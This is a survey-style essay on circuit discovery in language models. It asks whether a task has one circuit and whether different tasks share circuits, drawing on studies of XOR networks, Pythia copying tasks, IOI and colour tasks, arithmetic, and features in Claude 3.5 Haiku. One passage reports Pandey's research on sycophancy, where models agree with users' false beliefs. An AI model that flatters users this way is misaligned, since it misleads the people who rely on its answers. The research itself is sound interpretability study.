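Low accuracy is also an unreliable sign that a capability is gone. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the top eight AtP\* heads, the model chose the right name only 18% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the damaged model could still tell the two names apart but usually preferred the wrong one. Removing these heads also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the documented backups did.

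Information about gates might help limit such side effects. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for edges that one task needs but that must be absent for another. If the edge is only one input to an OR gate in the first task, deleting it should leave that task intact, as long as another input remains. They leave testing this to future work.

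## Does a task have only one circuit?

Several different circuits can pass the same tests for the same behaviour in the same model, although researchers often write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit" as if each task had exactly one. One possible reason is redundancy in the model. The method can also be responsible, because a test may be too lenient to separate competing descriptions of a network, or a search may pick different connections on each run.

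### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough for a complete search. Its main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron.

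They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible subgraph on its own, kept those that made no errors, and tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. In the second, they started from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A neuron counted as a match only if replacing its value with the one it had on another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted.

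The first search found 85 zero-error circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second search tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

A single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because nothing in the network fixes which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are. If everything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If the boundary is 0.7, it is an AND gate. Each choice affects which gates are possible in the next layer, so the options multiply. All these interpretations describe the same neurons and connections, so they show that the test for a valid interpretation is permissive, not that the network has redundant circuits.

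The 85 circuits are harder to classify. The search was exhaustive, so they can't be the result of variation between runs, and some may be real alternatives. But a zero-error circuit doesn't have to be minimal. If adding a connection to one introduces no errors, the count includes both versions, so the network may have fewer than 85 independent ways to compute XOR.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm to neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because they skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

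The networks had far fewer matching algorithms than zero-error circuits. In the basic version of the experiment, they averaged 2.7 matching algorithms and 52 zero-error circuits. For one XOR network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas matched.

It is unclear what these results predict for language models. Larger networks had more explanations, but when Méloux and colleagues kept the size fixed and trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each additional gate up to four. A language model is much larger than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but it also learns far more tasks, which would suggest fewer.

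They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, which they could not check.

### 75 circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target.

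They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Each band had 703 words and the same distribution of word lengths. The copying rule is identical in every band, so differences between circuits cannot come from the task.

Three runs of ACDC for each model and condition, with new words and prompts each time, produced 75 circuits. In the four models above 70M parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing any one of the 75 circuits lowered accuracy to 0.44% or less.

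The circuits initially seemed to specialise in different kinds of word. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger. Circuits from the same frequency band also shared more edges than circuits from different bands. On average, 74% of a circuit's edges were common to all five conditions in the smallest model, compared with 27% in the largest.

However, circuits from repeated searches within a band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Still, the circuits' accuracy on prompts from another search was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts.

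ACDC can produce this variation through borderline decisions about single edges. In Pythia-1.4B, it deleted an edge if doing so changed the output probabilities by less than 0.00063. If deleting an edge caused a change of 0.0006 with one set of prompts and 0.0007 with another, ACDC would delete the edge in the first case and keep it in the second. Each deletion also affects how important the remaining edges seem, so one borderline decision can change later ones.

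A separate gradient-based measure of importance supports this explanation. Edges that ACDC chose for only one band mostly ranked at or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while edges chosen for every band ranked well above it. Much of the variation between circuits therefore comes from the search.

### Do the different edges do different jobs?

If some edges handle only rare words, a circuit for rare words should do worse on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by running every circuit on every band. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower on other bands than on its own.

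In a second transfer test, they started with the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added a band's specific edges and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

| Pythia model | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Share that transfers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
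| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The specific edges are therefore useful, but nearly all of their benefit applies to every band.

This test may be weaker evidence about band-specific edges than it seems. Bayat Makou and colleagues define these edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gain on a band's own words matches the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The added edges may therefore have included some that several bands share, which would make high transfer less surprising. The first test does not have this problem because it uses complete circuits.

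The averages also hide a difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though those for common words may use the same mechanism and lack only some useful edges.

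On its own, the universal core kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, a looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core reached about 12% accuracy, the looser core about 87%, and the full circuit about 88%.

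Even the universal core contains most of the heads known to copy repeated text. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. The 75 circuits therefore probably capture one copying mechanism in each model and differ because the search can select somewhat different edges.

This does not rule out redundancy in the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results directly show that the search is unstable and that more than one subgraph is valid. They consider the results consistent with independent pathways, but not direct evidence of them. Testing for such pathways would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

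In their experiments, removing any single circuit almost eliminated the behaviour, which counts against the strongest form of redundancy, where the model has a complete spare circuit. Any alternative routes probably share edges that the behaviour requires. The evidence is not conclusive, because the removed edges still carried values, taken from prompts without a repetition, and those misleading values could also have disrupted a spare circuit.

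### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two separate mechanisms to check that their method could detect both. The first token of each prompt is a cue. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other cue, it must answer the query from a fixed table memorised in training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

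Of ten small transformers with four layers each, seven learned both the copying rule and the memorised rule. In six of those seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but left the memorised rule intact, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the opposite. The ablations therefore showed, before any circuit search began, that these six models had two separate mechanisms.

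In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Circuit size alone would produce an index of 0.14. In a choice between the two rules' answers, where guessing would give 50%, the circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule but 57.7% on the other. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

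The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. They could miss a subtler difference in a pretrained model.

Circuits found with EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching, also had no consistent advantage on their own word bands. Their edges were largely different from the ones ACDC chose, which is further evidence that the choice of method affects which edges end up in a circuit. The EAP-IG circuits were less faithful, needing between 1.5 and 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to recover half of the full model's accuracy.

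Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands without using any of the circuits. They replaced one prompt's residual stream at the last position with another's. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that a model represents answers the same way across bands than that it computes them the same way.

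### A second task

The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject–verb agreement. In this task, the model must choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". This produced another 75 circuits. The main comparison used three frequency bands with nouns of matching length.

Circuits from different bands again differed in structure, but only about as much as circuits from repeated searches within one band. Between 94% and 99% of the gain from band-specific edges transferred to the other bands. Circuits scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points higher on their own band, but this advantage was statistically reliable only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed about as well as the full circuits.

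Unlike in the copying task, the circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer was better from common nouns to rare ones than the reverse. This fits the idea that circuit size caused the lopsided transfer in the copying task.

### Scoring edges or whole components

Whether circuits look different also depends on how researchers score them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected and ablates the rest. Component-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit.

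The second method can keep far more of the model than the search selected. Pythia-1.4B has 408 components and 80,581 edges, or about 200 outgoing edges per component. A circuit with one outgoing edge from each component and one from the token embeddings would contain about 0.5% of the model's edges, but component-level evaluation would restore the rest, so the circuit would score exactly as well as the full model.

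In the copying task, the universal core scored between 12% and 62% at the edge level, depending on the model, and between 51% and 99% at the component level. The gap between the two scores was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The universal core lacks many edges that the full circuits contain, so scoring by component can inflate its score more than it could for a more complete circuit.

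Component-level scoring also hides differences between the circuits that separate searches find. If two circuits have the same components but different edges, this method runs the same subgraph for both and gives them identical scores.

Component-level evaluation is still appropriate for claims about components. The 26-head IOI circuit scored 87% on faithfulness in a test that removed heads outside the circuit but left the connections among the remaining heads in place. The score therefore supports the choice of heads more than it supports any particular set of connections between them.

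### Several heads writing the same answer

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an older study that did not use an automated search, found evidence of parallel pathways in a larger model, Llama-2 7B. It examined chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model was given puzzles about invented creatures, whose made-up names kept it from relying on facts it had memorised. In one puzzle, all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, and the model has to decide whether Max is bright.

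The researchers narrowed the analysis to a subset of heads that could complete the steps with about 90% accuracy without the others. They converted each head's output into tokens and found that several heads, all in the second half of the model, wrote the same answer at each step. They then traced where each head got the answer. Some pathways led back to the question, others to text the model had already generated, and others to worked examples earlier in the prompt.

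The heads drew on different sources at different steps. In the first few steps, the generated text did not yet contain the answer, so the heads had to get it from elsewhere. Steps that combined two earlier statements relied more on the generated text. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes similar findings in which models try to answer directly from the question while also working through the steps.

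Several heads contributed to the same answer at once, so this is evidence about the model rather than a product of unstable searches. But it does not show that any one pathway would be enough on its own. Dutta and colleagues chose not to switch pathways off individually, because compensation would have made the results hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the study as an example of interchangeable parallel circuits, but the experiment did not show that the pathways were interchangeable.

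Dutta and colleagues also conclude that the pathways implement different algorithms. That may be true, but two heads could use the same algorithm to copy an answer from different places.

### Finer differences and the choice of a circuit

Comparing the Pythia circuits by their edges could miss finer differences. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all prompt positions at once. If an edge mattered at one position for rare words and at another for common words, both circuits would include it at every position, and transfer would look better than it should. In a further check, the positions at which shared edges mattered differed slightly more between bands than between repeated searches. The experiments also did not examine learned features, so two bands could use different features inside the same component.

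The evidence is also limited to small models and simple tasks. Méloux and colleagues studied tiny MLPs, not transformers, and the Pythia experiments covered one model family and two tasks with short, fixed prompts. It is still unknown whether richer tasks or much larger models have as many valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid circuits may not be a problem for someone who wants only to predict or control a network's behaviour. It matters more to someone who wants to know which computation the network performs. The team considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments sparsity did not single out one explanation, and one extra neuron seemed a poor reason to reject a circuit that explained the behaviour in a completely different way.

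Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This removes much of the noise, but it can also remove real redundancy. Suppose two edges feed an OR gate and each search keeps only one of them. After three searches, one edge will have appeared at least twice and the other at most once, so the combined circuit will omit a working alternative.

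## Do different tasks use the same circuit?

Two tasks can share most of a circuit even when their prompts have little in common, but many pairs share only a few general-purpose heads. Merullo and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-2 Medium uses largely the same attention heads to identify an indirect object and to name the colour of an object. They were responding to the common criticism that each circuit explains only one task. They argue that if a model used separate parts for every task, having a circuit for each one would be no more useful than having the full model.

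### Names and colours

Merullo and colleagues adapted their Colored Objects task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The prompt begins with a solved example about other objects, which is enough to make the model answer with a colour.

GPT-2 small did poorly on the task, so the experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in 24 layers. On 1,000 prompts, this model always chose one of the three colours in the final question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On IOI, it preferred the right name every time.

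They traced both circuits with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. The circuits have three stages in common:

| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second "John" | Mostly the same heads respond to the second "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Three inhibition heads steer them away from "John" | Three content-gatherer heads steer them towards "blue" |
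| Write the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary", and a negative mover lowers "John" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |

The main difference is in the middle stage. The content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the last token to the question, mainly to the object's name and the word "color". They use the repetition as a positive signal, whereas the inhibition heads use it as a negative one.

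The two most important mover heads for colours, 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference, and both also copy names in IOI. But the heads' relative importance differs between the tasks, and head 18.5 matters much more for names than for colours.

The other difference is the negative mover, head 19.1, which has the largest direct effect of any head on IOI but hardly affects Colored Objects. It helps the model by attending to the repeated name and lowering its logit, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name.

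### How unusual is an overlap of 78%?

Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 heads. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and the negative mover, for 29 in total, and the Colored Objects circuit also has three content gatherers, for 28. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads between them, so their Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78.

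If someone drew 29 heads and then 28 heads at random from the model's 384, the two sets would share

29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

heads on average, with a Jaccard index of about 0.04. The real circuits share about twelve times as many.

This baseline is too low because it treats every layer as equally likely. Mover heads have to come after the heads that direct them, so two circuits of this kind would have similar numbers of heads in each layer even if they used different heads. A layer-matched baseline corrects for this by drawing as many heads from each layer as the real circuits contain. If both circuits used only the same 12 layers, the draw would be from 192 heads and the expected overlap would double to 4.2. With only six layers, it would be 8.5, still far below 25.

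Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used both kinds of baseline to compare two tasks in newer models. One task tests whether a model agrees with a user's false belief, and the other contrasts true and false statements. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between the two conditions of each task, then compared the top heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the tasks shared a median of 67% of their top heads, equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 0.5. The overlap remained statistically significant in all eight models that Pandey tested with a layer-matched baseline. Above-chance overlap alone is weak evidence that two tasks share a circuit, because even unrelated control tasks overlapped four to seven times as much as chance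 would predict.

A head can rank high for two tasks without being necessary for both. When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Judging statements may not depend on the information these heads carry, or other components may have compensated for their loss.

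Overlap scores also depend on how researchers choose the components to compare. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports high overlap between lists of top-scoring heads when the selection procedure always broke ties the same way, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke them at random. Ties are unlikely to explain the result in GPT-2 Medium, but Merullo and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. They picked 2% because it was the lowest threshold that included the known members of both circuits, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

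Their count also covers only attention heads. In the larger comparison by Li and Subramani, MLP blocks made up the vast majority of the components shared by all tasks. Including MLP blocks could therefore change the figure for the same pair of tasks.

### Making one circuit behave like the other

Merullo and colleagues first checked that they had described the Colored Objects circuit correctly. They stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, and accuracy fell to 35%, close to random guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%. This confirms what the content gatherers do, but it is weak evidence about reuse, because the content gatherers are the part that the IOI circuit lacks.

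A second experiment tested the connection between the inhibition heads and the movers. The inhibition heads are active on the Colored Objects task, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is idle.

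If these heads worked as they do in IOI, they should help the model when they attend to the wrong answers. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced each of the four heads to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes. The movers also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, they attended 8.7% less to the wrong colours on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Heads that had contributed more before the adjustment generally had larger increases.

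This is stronger evidence than overlap because a head can matter in two tasks for different reasons. The researchers used the IOI circuit to predict how the inhibition heads would affect the mover heads in a different task. The prediction would have failed if the inhibition heads influenced the mover heads only when the answers were names, because the mover heads would not then have attended less to the wrong colours.

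Some of the improvement is less informative. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was almost certain to help. The method also requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it is not a practical way to make the model more accurate.

The experiment shows that the inhibition heads' connection to the movers still works in the colour task when the inhibition heads receive the right signal. It does not show that GPT-2 Medium normally uses these heads to answer questions about colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question mentions normally reaches the inhibition heads too late, because the content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

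A follow-up, *Talking Heads* (2024), identified two directions in GPT-2 small that seem to carry a signal from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9. These directions also separated repeated tokens from unrepeated ones in long sequences of random tokens, so the signal is not specific to names.

### Tasks with less in common

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because, like IOI, it requires picking one answer from several in the prompt, so the 78% figure is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. Their preliminary work on less similar tasks found almost no overlap with IOI. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats their study as evidence that reuse can occur, not as a reason to assume it elsewhere.

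Their main contrast is a task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to seven attention heads and four MLP blocks. The heads attend to "32" and pass it to the end of the prompt, where the MLP blocks raise the probability of later years. When the rest of the model received prompts with a start year ending in "01", this circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance.

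Merullo and colleagues describe the overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small as essentially zero. The published lists share two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, but sets of 7 and 26 heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would share 1.3 on average. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are both induction heads in the IOI circuit. They may do the same job in this task, since the prompt ends with a second "17" and an induction head would attend to the "32" that followed the first.

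In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues also compared IOI and Colored Objects with the greater-than task and a task in which the model names a country's capital, completing prompts such as "The capital of France is".

| Circuit | Components | Shared with IOI | Shared with Colored Objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Greater-than | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Capitals | 16 | 4 | 4 |

These counts overstate how much the circuits' heads differ, because the two new circuits each include nine MLP blocks, which cannot match anything in circuits that contain only heads. Greater-than shares three of its nine heads with IOI and four with Colored Objects, and capitals shares four of its seven with both. The overlap expected by chance is less than one head in every case.

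The shared heads have recognisable functions. Greater-than shares three induction heads with both IOI and Colored Objects, and a mover head with Colored Objects. The four heads in the capitals circuit are mover heads, which attend to the country and write its capital. A task can therefore share its last step with IOI but do most of its earlier processing in other components.

Induction heads are the most general of the reused parts in these comparisons. Merullo and colleagues tested attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. They found that many of the heads that detect repetition in both IOI and Colored Objects were strong induction or duplicate-token heads. They also cite evidence that induction heads help models learn from examples in a prompt.

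Tasks may share fewer of the same heads in larger models. When Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, IOI and Colored Objects had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers on Colored Objects, and a fifth acted as a negative mover. A larger model can have more heads of the same type, so two tasks may rely on different ones. This preliminary analysis did not trace the full circuits.

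*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that related tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, shared many of the attention heads that represent which task a model is doing. Unrelated tasks often used separate sets of these heads. Even a shared head often produced different outputs in different tasks.

### Numbers, months and arithmetic

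Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more obviously related tasks. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals ("1 2 3"), number words ("one two three") or months, with the items spread across short sentences about people or objects. The answers differ, but each task requires finding the latest item in the sequence and giving the next one.

For each task, Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time as long as the remaining circuit kept at least 80% of the model's logit difference. Four heads were important in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance each circuit lost without them.

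| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 appears to detect neighbouring items in a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals in random order, it linked the months to each other but not the numerals. Head 7.11 passes information about recent items to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the latest item and promotes the next one. Most of the final step seems to happen in the MLP block in layer 9. Removing this block lowered performance by more than 90% in every task, and converting the residual stream into tokens usually gave the right answer only after the block.

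Head 9.1 and the same MLP block also belong to the greater-than circuit, so GPT-2 small may use them for several tasks that depend on order. But the two studies used different methods, and the components may not do exactly the same thing in both circuits. Head 9.1 promotes the next item in a sequence, while the heads in the greater-than circuit seem to pass on the start year itself.

Lan and colleagues also tested arithmetic in Llama-2 7B. Removing the attention heads of any one sequence circuit made the model fail on 98–100% of two-digit additions and 92–96% of subtractions. Removing random heads made it fail on 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. They conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits.

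The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. The circuits had 80 to 100 components, and removing so many important parts could disable general abilities that almost any prompt requires. All the tasks in this comparison involve numbers, so the results do not show whether the damage was specific to arithmetic. Testing the damaged model on a task without numbers would help tell these explanations apart.

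### Combining circuits

If circuits consist of reusable parts, combining two circuits may produce one that performs a third task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small model with 58 million parameters that was trained to edit strings of symbols. The model's ten operations include copying a string (A B C becomes A B C), reversing it (C B A), repeating it (A B C A B C) and echoing its last symbol (A B C C).

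The nodes in these circuits are individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP modules, rather than whole components. Mondorf and colleagues learned a mask for each operation that selected which numbers to keep, and replaced the rest with their averages on that operation. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. This may not be far above chance for the larger circuits. The largest one kept 39% of the nodes, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24.

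When run on the copying task, the circuit for repeating a string was 90% accurate, but the copying circuit could not repeat strings. The copying circuit is the smallest of the ten and lies largely inside the others, which fits the idea that several operations include a copying step. The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether one could perform the other's task. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more than most, with overlap indices of 0.36 to 0.42, but they were worse at one another's tasks than other circuits were.

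Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every node that appeared in either one:

| Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Copy | repeat: 90% | reverse: 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | swap: 27% | reverse: 96% | 45% |
| Echo | repeat: cannot do it | reverse: cannot do it | 78% |

The echo result suggests that nodes from different circuits can together perform a task that neither circuit can perform alone. But the full model had already learned to echo strings, so the combined circuit may contain enough of the existing echo mechanism to work. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the model's activations towards a state in which the model can perform one of its trained operations. In that case, the combined circuit would not be carrying out repetition and reversal as separate steps.

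Nodes outside a circuit also influence the result. They are fixed at their average values from one operation, which can push the model towards performing that operation. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge this influence, and they found different nodes when they used zero ablation.

### Addition inside other tasks

A shared attention head may still do different things in different prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for reuse at a finer level by studying learned features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how features influenced one another on individual prompts and tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

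To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the approximate size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues searched for other text that activated this feature and found it in places with no plus sign:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, an observation started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so it would end at minute 45.
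- In a table of costs, each entry was the previous one plus a fixed amount.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36.

In the journal example, replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the same addition mechanism for dates. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but its indirect effect through later features was enough to change the answer.

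This experiment is good evidence of reuse in that citation, but it does not show how much of the model's arithmetic works this way. Lindsey and colleagues found the examples by starting from the feature, so their search would have missed additions that do not use it. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. How the model recognises that a citation or a table requires addition remains unexplained.

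The same addition features can also supply either a final answer or an input to another calculation. In a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3, the model correctly gives 27. The features for 4 + 5 still promote "9" as the answer, but when other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

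## Does shared circuitry show a shared algorithm?

A model can use the same components for two tasks without using the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues supported their claim of a shared algorithm with an intervention on four heads as well as the 78% overlap, but many comparisons measure only overlap. Li and Subramani found that even tasks as different as addition and school science questions share many of their most important components.

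### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions.

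For each example, they estimated the importance of every component using two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its per-example circuits. They then repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons in place of components.

Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Each example's circuit contains 70 of Llama-3.2-3B's 700 components. If 63 of those 70 belong to the task's circuit, the share for that example is 90%.

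The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without each of the other five. For ARC Challenge in Llama-3.2-3B, the first version of the study reported losses of 41 and 40 percentage points, a gap of 1 point.

The table gives the average gaps in the revised study, in percentage points.

| Units | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
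|---|---|---:|---:|
| Components | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits were consistent (a median of 88.6% with EAP-IG) but not specific. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but their median consistency was only 3.9%.

Recurring neurons can be important even when consistency is low. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% for each example is almost 24,000 neurons, and only about 850 belong to the addition circuit. Ablating those 850 still reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero.

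The average RelP gap for components comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points in each. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Ablating the RelP circuits also did little more damage than ablating random components. The extra drop was 11% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG circuits.

### Few MLP blocks to choose from

Much of the overlap between component circuits follows from how few MLP blocks a model has. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks most of those blocks in the top 10% of components. The circuit for an addition example contains, on average, 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. Two circuits of 24 MLP blocks each must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or 0.85, whatever the tasks are. The usual chance baseline for circuits of this size, about 0.05,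 does not account for this constraint.

Ablating such a circuit disables nearly every MLP block in the model, so unsurprisingly every task suffers. Llama-3.2-3B is a less extreme case because its circuits also contain many heads, but an average addition example still uses all 28 MLP blocks, and an average ARC Challenge example uses 17. The specificity gap also cannot show a difference when ablating either the task's own circuit or another task's destroys the behaviour. In the first version of the study, addition in this model lost 99 points whichever of the two Li and Subramani removed.

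In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The other three are attention heads. Six random sets of about 40 heads would almost never have even one head in common, so these three are probably there for a reason, but they do not all behave alike:

- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it may be idle.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that marker and the prompt. In the three multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.
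- Head 15.18 attends mainly to the prompt. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in logic, and 47% to the names in IOI.

Head 15.18 is the best candidate for a step the tasks share, such as looking up the relevant part of the prompt. But its attention pattern does not show what the head does with the information.

Recurring components can also appear before a model can do the tasks. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens, using a stricter rule that a component had to appear in 95% of examples. Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. The model was then near chance on addition, ARC and CopyColors, so the recurring components could not yet have been solving those tasks.

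### The exceptions: addition and IOI

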